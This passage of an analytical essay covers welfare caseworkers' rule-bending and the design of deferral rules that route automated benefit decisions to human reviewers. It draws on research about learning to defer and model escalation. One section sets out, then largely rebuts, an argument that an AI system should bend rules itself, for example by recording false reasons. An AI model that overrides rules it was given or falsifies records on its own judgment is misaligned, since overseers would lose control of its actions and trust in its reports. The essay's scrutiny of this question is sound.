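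Caseworkers may also behave differently with real clients. Diop-Christensen found that under new sanction rules, many welfare workers moved clients to other benefit schemes instead of sanctioning them, particularly the weakest of the unemployed. Some of these moves may have been lawful, which would make them discretion rather than rule-bending. But they suggest that caseworkers do protect weak clients when they have an alternative to a sanction, and Hansen's experiment covered only sanctions.

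A client's manner also matters. *Public Service Motivation and Prosocial Rule-Breaking* (Weißmüller, De Waele and van Witteloostuijn, 2022) draws on 928 responses to written scenarios in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Participants were much more willing to break a rule for a likeable client, and an unpleasant manner reduced their willingness more than a pleasant one increased it. Participants strongly motivated to serve the public also tended to be more willing to break rules, although this varied between countries and the evidence is tentative. An agency that appoints its most dedicated staff as reviewers may therefore increase rule-bending without making it fairer.

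In *Is It Going Above and Beyond or Breaking the Rules?*, Wolff ran a survey experiment with 3,485 citizens, varying whether an official followed a rule or broke it to help a client, as well as the client's outcome and identity. The public seems to prefer that officials follow the rules, since people on average agreed more with officials who did. They were more accepting of rule-breaking when the client ended up better off, but that is little help to a caseworker, who has to decide before she knows the outcome. The client's race, gender and apparent deservingness at first seemed to make no significant difference, but Wolff later found that agreement sometimes depended on race and gender. Patterns found only on a second look are more often due to chance, but this one is still a reason not to decide which exceptions are acceptable by polling people about individual clients.

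### Repair, mercy and favouritism

The caseworker who excuses the father at the hospital may be repairing a badly written rule. The rule is meant to make jobseekers turn up, and whoever drafted it made allowance for jobseekers who fall ill but overlooked those whose children need care. Any parent with an injured child would face the same problem, and she would excuse them all.

Mercy is different because the rule itself may be fine. Suppose another man forgot his appointment in the week after his wife's funeral. A rule that excused forgetting would be useless, but taking two weeks' money from him would be cruel. The agency could add an exception for bereavement, but then someone else would forget for a forgivable reason that wasn't on the list.

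She may also just be favouring the father. He is cheerful and has a good work record, and she would have sanctioned a sullen man whose daughter had the same broken arm. Many officials have limited patience and a limited number of places to give out, so such favours can leave less for everyone else.

One decision can involve all three. The father's case exposes a gap in the rule, but if his caseworker closes the gap only for clients she likes, she helps the wrong people or too few people. Hansen's results fit this mixture. They show which clients caseworkers spared, but not whether each act of leniency was justified in itself.

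A designer can tell a faulty rule, mercy and favouritism apart by changing the facts of a case. The designer first takes a real case of rule-bending from the inventory, removes the client's identity, and asks several caseworkers whether they would excuse anyone in that situation. If they say yes and can state the reason as a general rule, the existing rule probably needs repair. If they agree about this client but can't state a rule that would cover him without excusing half the caseload, they are showing mercy. The designer then gives other caseworkers the same case with a different CV or a ruder client. If the answers change, the caseworkers are showing favouritism. Hansen planned for about 300 respondents, more than most single offices could supply, but a design like the Dutch one needs fewer people because each answers several times.

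### One missed appointment and four responses

The father discussed earlier missed his appointment without calling when he took his daughter to hospital with an arm she had broken at school. The agency is about to let a computer issue sanctions. The check-in desk will report who failed to appear, and the computer will stop their benefits unless they have a recorded illness or interview.

The agency could write the exception into the rule, so that it also excuses people who had to deal with a medical emergency involving someone in their care. The system would ask everyone who misses an appointment for the reason, and the father would pick the new one from the list. He would keep his benefit, and so would every other parent in his position. This is the best response when the rule needs repair, because it helps sullen people as much as likeable ones. But it wouldn't help the widower, and it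 may take a change in the law, which can be slow. The agency also has to decide what proof to accept. If it demands a hospital letter, some honest parents will lose their money because they don't have one.

A second option is to refer requests for exceptions to a human reviewer. Before stopping anyone's benefit, the system prompts the claimant for any reason that is not on the list, and refers everyone who gives one. The father writes two lines about the hospital, and a reviewer reads them. The claimant's answer may reveal an unforeseen exception that a deferral rule could not find in the data.

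Some claimants are much better at asking for exceptions than others. Suppose 100 people with work experience and 100 without it miss appointments for equally good reasons. If 80 of the first group and 40 of the second ask for an exception, a reviewer who grants every request will spare twice as many people with work experience. The agency would have reproduced Hansen's pattern even though the reviewer favoured no one. It can reduce the gap by putting the question to everyone in plain language, by telephone if necessary, and by letting a caseworker or relative make the request.

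Referral also achieves nothing if the reviewer has to apply the same rule as the computer. She would read about the broken arm and then either impose the sanction or bend the rule herself. The agency might therefore give named staff a formal power to depart from the rule, for instance where a sanction would be plainly out of proportion to its purpose. A team leader with this power could cancel the father's sanction and record the true reason, and she could do the same for the widower. The law would give her that choice, so she would not be bending the rule.

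The accurate record is a large part of the benefit. If the files show 40 children's emergencies in a year instead of 40 invented illnesses, the agency can see that it should change the rule. But a formal departure takes longer than a false entry, so busy staff may keep making false entries wherever the system lets them. The power can also be used for favouritism as easily as for mercy. To limit this, the agency could hide the client's work record and earlier caseworkers' opinions from the team leader when they have no bearing on the request, and compare how often different groups' requests succeed.

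Finally, the agency could end the practice. The computer would then stop the father's benefit, as the rule requires, and treat cheerful and sullen claimants alike. That is the right choice if caseworkers were only doing favours for people they liked. But it makes the policy harsher. Suppose 1,000 people a year miss appointments without a listed excuse and caseworkers used to spare 300 of them. Exact enforcement raises sanctions from 700 to 1,000, an increase of 43%, although nobody has changed the law. An agency that wants equal treatment without making the policy harsher could ask for a smaller penalty.

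For this rule, a sensible agency would add the exception for emergencies, let people request other exceptions, and give somebody the power to grant them. It would end any rule-bending that remains. Doing all this costs more than automation alone, and the agency should count that cost before it claims a saving.

### Whether an AI system should bend rules itself

All four responses leave the system applying whatever rule it has, with people making the exceptions. Someone might object that a capable AI system could make them too. If a language model asks the father what happened and understands his answer, it may seem perverse for it to stop his benefit. The argument can be set out in steps:

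1. Every general rule sometimes gives a result that defeats its purpose or is needlessly cruel.
2. In some of those cases, a caseworker ought to bend the rule.
3. The facts of the case make this right, whoever is deciding.
4. An AI system can recognise those facts.
5. No lawful route would produce the same result in time.
6. Therefore, when an AI system decides such a case, it ought to bend the rule.

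The first premise is hard to deny, since nobody can write rules that cover every situation. The second is a moral claim that a strict state agent would reject and a citizen agent would accept. Someone who rejects it thinks the caseworker should sanction the father and press for a better rule. The citizens Wolff studied leaned towards following rules, but their opinions cannot establish what a caseworker ought to do, so the argument has to assume that she is sometimes right to bend the rules.

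The fourth premise is already partly true and will become truer as models improve. A father who invents a broken arm may fool an AI system, but he may also fool a caseworker. The human record doesn't justify demanding perfection from AI, since overrides lowered accuracy among both the bail judges and the Swedish caseworkers. People who oppose AI rule-bending because models are weak will soon need a different objection.

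Scale is a better reason for doubt, and it weakens the third premise. A caseworker who excuses the father affects one family, but a system that excuses him would also excuse everyone whose case it can't distinguish from his. If it handles 200,000 missed appointments a year and bends the rule in 1% of them, it spares 2,000 people. It is then applying a second rule, which no legislature passed and no claimant can read. If the judgment behind that rule is wrong, the system repeats the same mistake 2,000 times, whereas caseworkers' mistakes at least differ from one another.

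Concern for equal treatment gives reasons both for and against letting an AI system bend rules. A system trained on past decisions about absences would probably learn to spare motivated clients with good CVs, because caseworkers did. But human rule-bending is hardly equal either. Caswell and Høybye-Mortensen (2015), in *Responses from the Frontline*, found substantial differences between Danish municipalities in the use of sanctions, and they argue that organisations shape how their staff behave. One system for the whole country could treat two fathers in different towns alike. This is the best argument for letting it bend rules, but it also strengthens the objection from scale. The more consistently the system makes an exception, the more that exception resembles a rule, and the less reason there is to leave it out of the published rules.

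Neither the caseworker nor the system has legal authority to excuse the father, but the agency's role differs in the two cases. When the caseworker bends the rule, she acts on her own account and the agency can correct her. But an agency that installs a system knowing it will set the law aside has itself adopted a policy of not applying the law. If the legislature approves of such exceptions, it can authorise them, and the system can then make them without bending the rule.

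Rule-bending also tends to depend on a false record. The computer would have to falsify records too, unless the agency gave it a field for "rule not applied". An agency willing to add that field could ask for the authority not to apply the rule.

Two AI companies took positions on these matters in the autumn of 2026. Both wrote about models in general, not benefit offices, and a stated position is not evidence of how a model will behave. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page draft for public consultation, which Microsoft intends to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It starts from the premise that "people matter more than AI" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft puts human control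 above finishing a task, and a model must fail at the task rather than work around the rules. On that view, the system may decline to sanction the father and hand his case back, but it may not mark him as ill.

OpenAI reaches a similar position by different reasoning. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants them to use good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The father's case is harder because the instructions do address it, and following them leads to a bad result. OpenAI had explained in March 2026 that when instructions conflict, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of those with higher authority, but here the letter of a single rule conflicts with its own spirit.

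*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a relevant passage from the revised Spec. In it, OpenAI warns that a model which only follows instructions literally fails in cases that people "did not fully anticipate". It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", since this replaces people's judgment with the model's own. The model may point out an overlooked consequence, but it must not treat its prediction of what people would decide as their actual decision. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself. Mowshowitz adds that the model should flag its disagreements and may not get around a prohibition indirectly. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

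So a model that followed the Spec would tell the agency that its rule seems to misfire for parents at a hospital, and would leave the sanction to someone with authority over it. A conscientious official does roughly the same when she can reach a superior. But the result also depends on whose intent the model serves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In a benefits office, the agency would normally be the developer. The father might be a user with less say than the agency, or might never deal with the model at all. He could still appeal to the value that OpenAI calls care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, but the model's faithfulness to the agency would not by itself protect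 him.

Both companies in effect deny the fifth premise, because they assume that the model can pass the problem to a person. Caseworkers often bend a rule because the proper route is slow or does not exist, but a designer can make the assumption true by providing a route in advance. The argument then holds only when nobody can answer in time and the delay would do serious harm.

When the system leaves one of those cases for a person to decide, the father keeps his benefit in the meantime if the case is about a sanction, but gets nothing if it is about a new claim. The agency should therefore obtain legal authority for a temporary measure, such as a suspended sanction or a provisional payment, and let the system apply it whenever it refers such a case.

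## Writing the rule that sends cases to a person

A deferral rule has to be a test that a computer can apply to every case before a person has read the case. The usual test compares the expected loss if the system decides with the expected loss if a person does.

Suppose the system is right about a case with probability p, and a wrong decision costs L. If the system decides, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. A review costs c, which should cover the claimant's wait as well as the reviewer's time, and the reviewer gets the case wrong with probability h. The expected loss from referral is then c + hL, so the system should refer the case when

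(1 − p)L > c + hL

Dividing by L and rearranging turns this into a threshold for p:

p < 1 − h − c/L

Suppose an agency's system stops the benefits of people who miss appointments without a valid excuse. The agency counts a wrong decision as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 4. If reviewers are wrong 8% of the time, the system should refer every case in which its chance of being right is below 1 − 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.88. If they are wrong only 3% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.93, so better reviewers should get more cases. But the agency shouldn't assume that its reviewers' error rate is low, because the bail judges and Swedish caseworkers did worse than an algorithm.

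### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule goes back to Chow, who in 1957 and 1970 studied recognition systems that could decline to classify an item. Engineers call this the reject option. Chow gave every rejection the same penalty. If that penalty covers only the review, the threshold in the example is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. For a yes/no question, the rule produces two cutoffs. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 0.2 for a rejection and 1 for a mistake, so the system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, no if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between.

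The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that rejection must cost more than a correct answer and less than a mistake. The upper limit is lower for a yes/no question, because a system that picks the likelier answer is right at least half the time. If a mistake costs L = 100 and the reviewer's error rate is h = 0.08, a review that costs more than 50 − 8 = 42 is never worth it.

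Chow also assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities are far off, and proposed separate thresholds for different answers.

A fixed penalty for deferring doesn't account for how well the person who receives the case will judge it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule it would pass such cases to a doctor, but the doctor might be even worse at spotting them. They proposed that a system should learn which cases the person handles better, and called this learning to defer. They proved that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is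 constant. They tested the idea on partly simulated data, with decision-makers who were biased, inconsistent, or had information the model lacked.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out a sounder way to train such a system. For each past case they need the data, the right answer and what the expert decided. Leaving aside the cost of review, the best rule is to defer whenever the model's chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. To learn this, they add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train the model to minimise

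loss = −log q(right answer) − E × log q(defer)

Here q is the share of the model's total score that an answer receives, and E is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. The right answer always earns credit, while "defer" earns credit only on cases the expert got right. With enough data, "defer" gets the highest score on cases where the expert is more likely to be right than the model.

The rule can use human knowledge that the model lacks. If caseworkers do better than the model on claims where a child's school is in another town, the system can learn to refer those claims without learning what the caseworkers find out. But the data has to include something that distinguishes those claims from the rest.

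Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can concentrate on cases the expert handles badly. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unsuitable for real organisations, because if several reviewers are off sick, the system will have to decide cases to which the model was trained to give less weight.

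### Unequal errors and conformal prediction

So far a wrong decision has had a single cost, but in most benefits a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, set out the costs separately. Suppose that in child benefit a wrongful refusal costs 100 and a wrongful payment 20, a review still costs 4, and reviewers are wrong 3% of the time whichever answer is right. If e is the probability that the claimant is entitled, the expected losses are:

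pay: 20(1 − e)

refuse: 100e

refer: 4 + 0.03 × [100e + 20(1 − e)] = 4.6 + 2.4e

Paying costs least when e is above 0.69, and refusing costs least when e is below 0.05. So the system can pay when it is about 69% sure that the claimant is entitled, but it must be 95% sure that she is not before it refuses. A single confidence threshold for both decisions would either refer many harmless payments to a person or allow many doubtful refusals.

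Singh and colleagues combine these costs with conformal prediction, another way to decide when a model's confidence is high enough. An agency sets aside past cases with known answers and records the probability the model gave the right answer in each. It then finds the cutoff that 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new case, the system lists every answer whose probability reaches the cutoff. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor. The system decides the case if the list has exactly one answer and otherwise refers it to a person.

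The 90% is an average over all cases, so the guarantee can hold even when the method fails on almost all the rare ones. Suppose 6% of reports to a child protection agency concern a child in danger. The guarantee would still hold if the list contained the right answer for 96% of the safe children and only 1% of those in danger. Singh and colleagues found failures of this kind when they tested the method on 15 datasets, including credit card fraud, hospital admissions and truck breakdowns. On the most lopsided data, the list contained the right answer for less than 1% of the rare cases. Calculating a separate cutoff for each answer raised that share by an average of 61.7 percentage points. The lower cutoff for the rare answer also puts it on more lists, so more cases go to a person.

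They also derive the highest review cost at which referral still pays:

break-even cost = (error cost per case without referral − error cost per case with it) / share of cases referred

If referral cuts the average error cost from 9 to 5 per case and the system refers a fifth of its cases, the break-even cost of a review is 4/0.2 = 20. This assumes reviewers are always right. If they err on 3% of referred cases (h = 0.03) and each error costs 100 (L = 100), their mistakes cost an average of 3 per review, which lowers the break-even cost to 17.

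### Several reviewers, and reviewers who change

An agency with several reviewers also has to choose among them. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) trained a system to pick one or more people with different strengths and biases. If reviews cost nothing, the best rule is for the system to decide a case itself when it is at least as likely to be right as the best available expert, and otherwise to send the case to that expert. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule is hard to learn. The standard training method rewards every expert who got a case right, which can leave the model itself poorly trained when several experts are right about the same cases. A correction that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026 rewards only the top-scoring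 of these experts and lowers the others' scores. Over time this can shut out a rare specialist, such as the one caseworker in a benefits office who understands foreign custody orders.

Training data are another obstacle. Standard methods need every expert's answer to every training case, but an agency's files usually record only one caseworker's decision. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, matched the accuracy of standard training with under 40% of the expert answers, and the method from Alves and colleagues needs only one answer per case. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid training a deferral rule. They use conformal prediction to list the plausible answers, then choose the expert with the best record of distinguishing between them. In some tests, this needed 91.3% fewer expert labels than the usual methods.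 These reductions are useful, but the evidence comes mostly from photographs, skin lesions and fraud alerts, often with simulated experts.

The formula also treats h as a constant, and two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts its referrals to the expert's recent record, and it beat standard methods in tests with simulated experts. In the missed-appointment example, if a reviewer's error rate rose from 3% to 8% during the day, the threshold should drop from 0.93 to 0.88. But a welfare office would struggle to apply this because it seldom learns within hours whether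 a decision was right.

The other study, *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), found that deferral systems send people a disproportionate share of rare cases. On a set of chest X-rays, three systems each referred 10% of all images but between 38% and 48% of those with the rare condition. Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People whose images were mostly of one kind made more mistakes on that kind than people who saw a balanced mix. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that a long run of the same answer made participants doubt their own judgment, though this explanation comes from exploratory analysis. If it holds for benefit claims, a deferral rule that sends a reviewer mostly hopeless claims could change the h it depends on, because the reviewer may start to grant some of them when so many refusals in a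 row feel wrong.

### A confident system and an unrecorded fact

In the missed appointments example, L = 100, c = 4 and h = 0.03, so the system refers cases when its reported chance of being right is below 0.93. Suppose people who care for a sick relative often have a valid excuse, but no database records that they are carers. The system reports a 0.97 chance of being right about them, but is right 60% of the time. By its own estimate, the expected loss is 3 if it decides the case and 4 + 3 = 7 if it refers it, so it keeps the case. The true expected loss from keeping it is (1 − 0.60) × 100 = 40.

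The figure of 7 holds only if the reviewer finds out about the relative. If she reads only the file the system read, she will probably be wrong about as often as the system, and the figure will rise to about 44.

A check of the system's accuracy may not reveal any problem. Suppose the system reports a confidence of 0.97 in each of 1,000 cases, 30 of which concern carers. It gets 12 of those 30 wrong, and 18 of the other 970. The total is 30 mistakes, exactly the 3% implied by its reported confidence. Separate cutoffs for each answer would not help either, because they only guarantee an average error rate across everyone with the same right answer, carers or not.

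Raising the threshold above 0.97 would be a bad remedy. Referring all 1,000 cases would cost 7,000, and leaving them with the system would cost 3,000. Referring only the 30 carers would cost 210 instead of 1,200, but the data do not identify them.

Suppose instead that the agency lets people ask for a person, and 100 of the 1,000 do so, including 20 of the carers. Referral saves 33 on each carer, or 660 in all, and loses about 5 on each of the other 80, or roughly 410. The trigger is worthwhile even though four out of five requests come from people whom the system would nearly always have judged correctly. It would break even if only about one request in seven came from a carer.

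Sometimes the person should supply the missing fact instead of taking over the case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a task that has four possible answers. Two yes/no facts together determine the right answer, but the model has only the first fact and the expert only the second. Each can rule out two answers and must guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. No deferral rule can do better, because it only chooses which of them answers. If the expert tells the model the second fact, the model is right every time. The paper also mentions a real gap of this sort in emergency medicine. A standard risk score for internal bleeding doesn't include blood-thinning drugs, but a doctor can ask whether the patient takes them.

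A system can also decide what to find out before it refers a case. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) studied systems that choose an expert and a source of extra information together, with a fee for each. One reviewer might need a school's attendance record that another could do without. For the carers, asking everyone who missed an appointment a single question would cost much less than a review.

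### When past decisions serve as the right answers

A probability of being right makes sense only if there is a right answer. In a hard choice, where neither option is better, the probability can measure only how predictable the agency's past choices were.

The threshold depends on the costs, which are also uncertain. With h = 0.03 and c = 4, the threshold is 0.93 if L, the cost of a wrongful sanction, is 100, 0.87 if L is 40, and 0.96 if L is 400. Because the claimant bears most of L and the agency bears most of c, an agency that considers only its own budget will set L too low and automate too much.

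The most serious difficulty is finding correct answers for the system to learn from. An agency may have only its caseworkers' past decisions. If it treats all of those as correct, including the prejudiced ones, then the caseworkers were right in every training case by definition, and the estimate of h is zero.

An agency might instead treat senior staff's decisions as correct and judge everyone else against them. Suppose 100 people with thin work records missed an appointment, and all had equally good excuses. Senior staff excused only the 40 they found likeable. One caseworker would excuse the same 40, and another would excuse all 100.

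| Measured against | First caseworker is right about | Second caseworker is right about |
|---|---|---|
| What senior staff decided | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Whether the excuse was good | 40 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

A system trained on the senior staff's decisions would send people with little work experience to the first caseworker, treating favouritism as expertise in such cases. This is a realistic danger, because Hansen found that Danish caseworkers go easier on clients with more work experience.

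In their work on learning to defer, Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, the system should defer to the doctor less often for that group. But the system can detect the bias only if its training data contain answers that do not share it. The method of Keswani and colleagues also needs true answers in addition to the experts' decisions.

An agency can collect better answers for a sample of old cases. It could contact the claimants to find out what is missing from the files, then have several people decide each case separately, without seeing the claimants' work records or earlier caseworkers' opinions. Where they still disagree after seeing the same facts, the agency should leave the case out of the training data and settle the question as policy. This is slow, so an agency may manage only a few hundred cases. That is enough to estimate h roughly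 for some broad types of case, but probably not for each reviewer.

### Comparing the triggers

A rule can send a case to a person when confidence falls below a threshold, when the decision is of a certain type, when someone asks for a review, or when a language model requests help. These triggers differ in which of the five kinds of caseworker judgment they can catch.

| Trigger | Judgments it can catch | What it costs | How it fails |
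|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Weighing recorded facts that conflict or are incomplete | Fewest reviews, but needs good data on past mistakes | The system is confident because it lacks a fact |
| Category, such as every refusal or every child removal | Exceptions and value choices within the category | A review of every such case, however plain | Harm occurs outside the category |
| Claimant's request | Unrecorded facts and unforeseen exceptions | A channel that everyone can use, and some needless reviews | People do not know that they can ask, or are afraid to |
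| Caseworker's request | What she learned by meeting someone | Time to meet people | She never meets the person, or asks only for people she likes |
| Language model's request | Contradictions and odd circumstances in text | Tests of each model, repeated after every update | The model misjudges its own accuracy |

A category trigger sends a case to a person however confident the system is, so it suits grave decisions. The fuel claim that lacks one document would reach a person because the system proposes to refuse it, but the claim from the mother whose son lives with his grandmother would not, because the system pays it. A category trigger is also easy to check because it needs no estimate of p. For example, an auditor can check that a person decided every child removal.

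Caseworkers can be good at noticing a system's mistakes, as the Allegheny hotline workers were, but those workers saw every report. Once a system decides most cases alone, a caseworker can request human review only for people she already deals with.

A language model's choice to ask is the newest trigger and the least predictable. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models cases from records of human decisions, including loan applications and hotel bookings. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. It was usually also told how accurate a simple decision tree had been on cases of that type. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its cases. The estimate was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which belong to the same family. For two models it was above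 100%, which implies that they would hand over more than half their cases even if they were certain to be right. A model's size did not predict how cautious it would be.

When the models received no accuracy figure, they overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one type of loan application and overestimated it by 27 points on one type of online comment.

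Instructions helped if the model had time to reason. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a mistake is four times as bad as asking, which means a model should ideally ask when its chance of being right is below 75%. With this instruction and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. A small Qwen model that they trained to write out the calculation got almost every choice right when it was given an accuracy figure, but only about 84% right when it had to make one up. Newer models may well do better, but applying the formula was easier than estimating accuracy. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) similarly concludes that, for agents that can escalate in the middle of a task, improving their estimate of whether they will succeed matters more than refining the rule that uses it.

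In the experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, a prediction also counted as correct if it matched what people had decided. If people had unfairly refused a loan, a model that predicted the refusal was counted as correct, so there was no reason to refer the case to a person.

### A combined rule for child benefit

Because the triggers fail in different places, a sensible rule refers a case if any one of them applies. A rule for child benefit could work like this:

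1. Ask every claimant where the child usually sleeps and who looks after him. Refer the claim if the answer conflicts with the register.
2. Refer every claim that the system would refuse or reduce.
3. Refer any other claim if the estimated chance that the claimant is entitled is below 0.69.
4. Refer a claim if the claimant, someone else who cares for the child, or an official who knows the family asks for a person.
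5. Let a language model read the written answers and refer claims that seem unusual, but never let it cancel a referral.
6. Refer a small random sample of the remaining claims.

Step 2 is stricter than the earlier calculation, which would let the system refuse a claimant whose chance of being entitled was below 5%. That estimate covers only whether she qualifies under the rule as written. A person has to consider whether the rule ought to exclude her before a family loses the money.

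The threshold in step 3 should change if reviewers fall behind, since *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best threshold depends on the backlog. The paper also shows why step 6 is necessary, because a system that learns the right answer only for the cases it refers may stay overconfident about the others indefinitely.

Suppose a rule based on confidence alone would refer 500 of 10,000 claims, and the combined rule would refer 1,600. At 4 per review, the additional 1,100 reviews cost 4,400. They break even if they prevent 44 more wrongful refusals than the reviewers cause, or a larger number of wrongful payments. An agency can count both by running the rule for a few months.

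Under this rule, the mother from the child benefit example is asked where her son usually sleeps. If she answers that he sleeps at his grandmother's, the claim goes to a reviewer, even if the system's confidence that it should pay is 97%. If she gives her own address because she thinks the form requires the official address, and nobody asks for a person, the system pays. Only the random sample could bring that claim to a reviewer, who would have to ask about the grandmother.

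## Giving reviewers the time, information and authority to judge

A deferral rule can send a reviewer the claim for the boy at his grandmother's, but the reviewer still has to find out where he lives and decide whether it matters. If she has five minutes and no way to reach his mother, she will probably approve whatever the system proposed, and the referral will have delayed the claim without adding any judgment.

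Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can intervene in an AI system's work only if she understands enough to see that something is wrong and has enough control to change it. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Even a reviewer with full formal authority can lack the means, because disagreeing with a system takes time and sometimes courage.

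### Overrides as a limited budget

Most research treats each override as a separate choice. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, instead model a caseworker who has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period two households compete for one place, for instance in transitional housing, and the official rule gives it to the more vulnerable household. The caseworker can override the rule if the other household would benefit more. The gain from doing so is

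Δ = max(0, I_other − I_vulnerable)

where I is how much a household's welfare would improve if it got the place. If the more vulnerable household would also benefit more, the gain is zero and she has no reason to override.

An override that she uses today is gone tomorrow, so she should use one only if the gain is at least as large as the value of saving it:

override if Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

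Here τ is the number of periods left, counting the current one, and k is the number of overrides she still has. V is the total welfare she can expect from the later periods, so the right-hand side is what one more override would be worth to her in those periods.

The simplest interesting case has two periods and one override (T = 2, K = 1). Suppose the households' improvements follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that small improvements are common and large ones rare. In the second period she has nothing left to save for and will use the override for any gain at all. There is a gain half the time, and it averages 1 when there is one, so a saved override is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. That is her threshold in the first period. The chance that the first gain reaches it is

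P(Δ ≥ 0.5) = 0.5 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.30

She therefore uses the override in the first period about 30% of the time, although it would do some good 50% of the time. In roughly two out of five cases that she could improve, she knowingly lets the official rule stand, and an auditor who saw only her decisions would think she agreed with it.

With this strategy, her override adds 0.80 to welfare on average, compared with 0.75 if she used it at the first opportunity. Without a limit, her overrides would add 1.00, so the limit removes a fifth of what her judgment could contribute, even when she plans perfectly.

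Pokharel and colleagues also prove that how often she overrides does not depend on the size of the stakes. If every household stood to gain ten times as much, her threshold would be ten times as high and she would still override 30% of the time. The rate does depend on how the gains are distributed. When most gains are modest but a few are enormous, she should wait for one of the enormous ones. In one family of distributions, her first-period override rate falls from 32% to 20% as extreme gains become more common, even though the average gain from a place stays the same. An agency therefore cannot conclude from a low override rate that little is at stake.

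Few agencies issue a fixed number of overrides, but a shortage of time has much the same effect. Suppose a reviewer has six hours for 40 referred claims. Approving the system's proposal takes four minutes, and a proper review takes 30. Approving all 40 would take 160 minutes, leaving 200. Each proper review takes 26 minutes more than an approval, so she has time for seven. She has to choose those seven before she knows what she will find, which puts her in a worse position than the caseworker in the model, who sees the gain from an override before deciding whether to use one.

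Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. As in their earlier study, they used a short decision tree to stand in for the usual rule and counted caseworkers' departures from it. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter instead were 19% lower if about four more people than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. Those odds were 16% higher when about six more people than usual had left the shelters. The odds that caseworkers would depart from the tree were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

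The model can account for both patterns. An override gives up less when a place is free, and if gains are all fairly similar, there is little reason to save overrides for later in the week. But Pokharel and colleagues are careful about how much this proves. Any theory in which scarcity shapes discretion would predict the effect of free places. The Monday peak might come from staffing, or from households that waited all weekend and arrived in a worse state, so that judgment and the usual rule disagreed more often. Nobody observed the gains, and the rule itself is a reconstruction. The finding about free places is more useful to an auditor, since a reviewer's overrides may change from week to week because places have opened up, even if her judgment has not changed.

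### Fatigue and queues in the deferral rule

A deferral rule can account for some of these limits. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as depending on how many cases she has already handled in a session. In one version, she starts at 90% accuracy, improves to 100% as she warms up, and then declines towards 70%. Each referral therefore takes up her time and can also make her less reliable on later cases. The system learns when to refer cases within an upper and a lower limit on her workload. It was more accurate than methods that assume constant performance, for the same share of referred cases.

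The reviewers in these tests were simulated and the cases were images. The simulated reviewers recovered only between sessions, so the results cannot show whether a break during a session would help. A benefits office should also be wary of copying the rule because, when the reviewer is badly tired, the system may keep a hard case and decide it alone. That makes sense if somebody needs an answer at once, but most claims can wait until the next morning, when the reviewer is rested.

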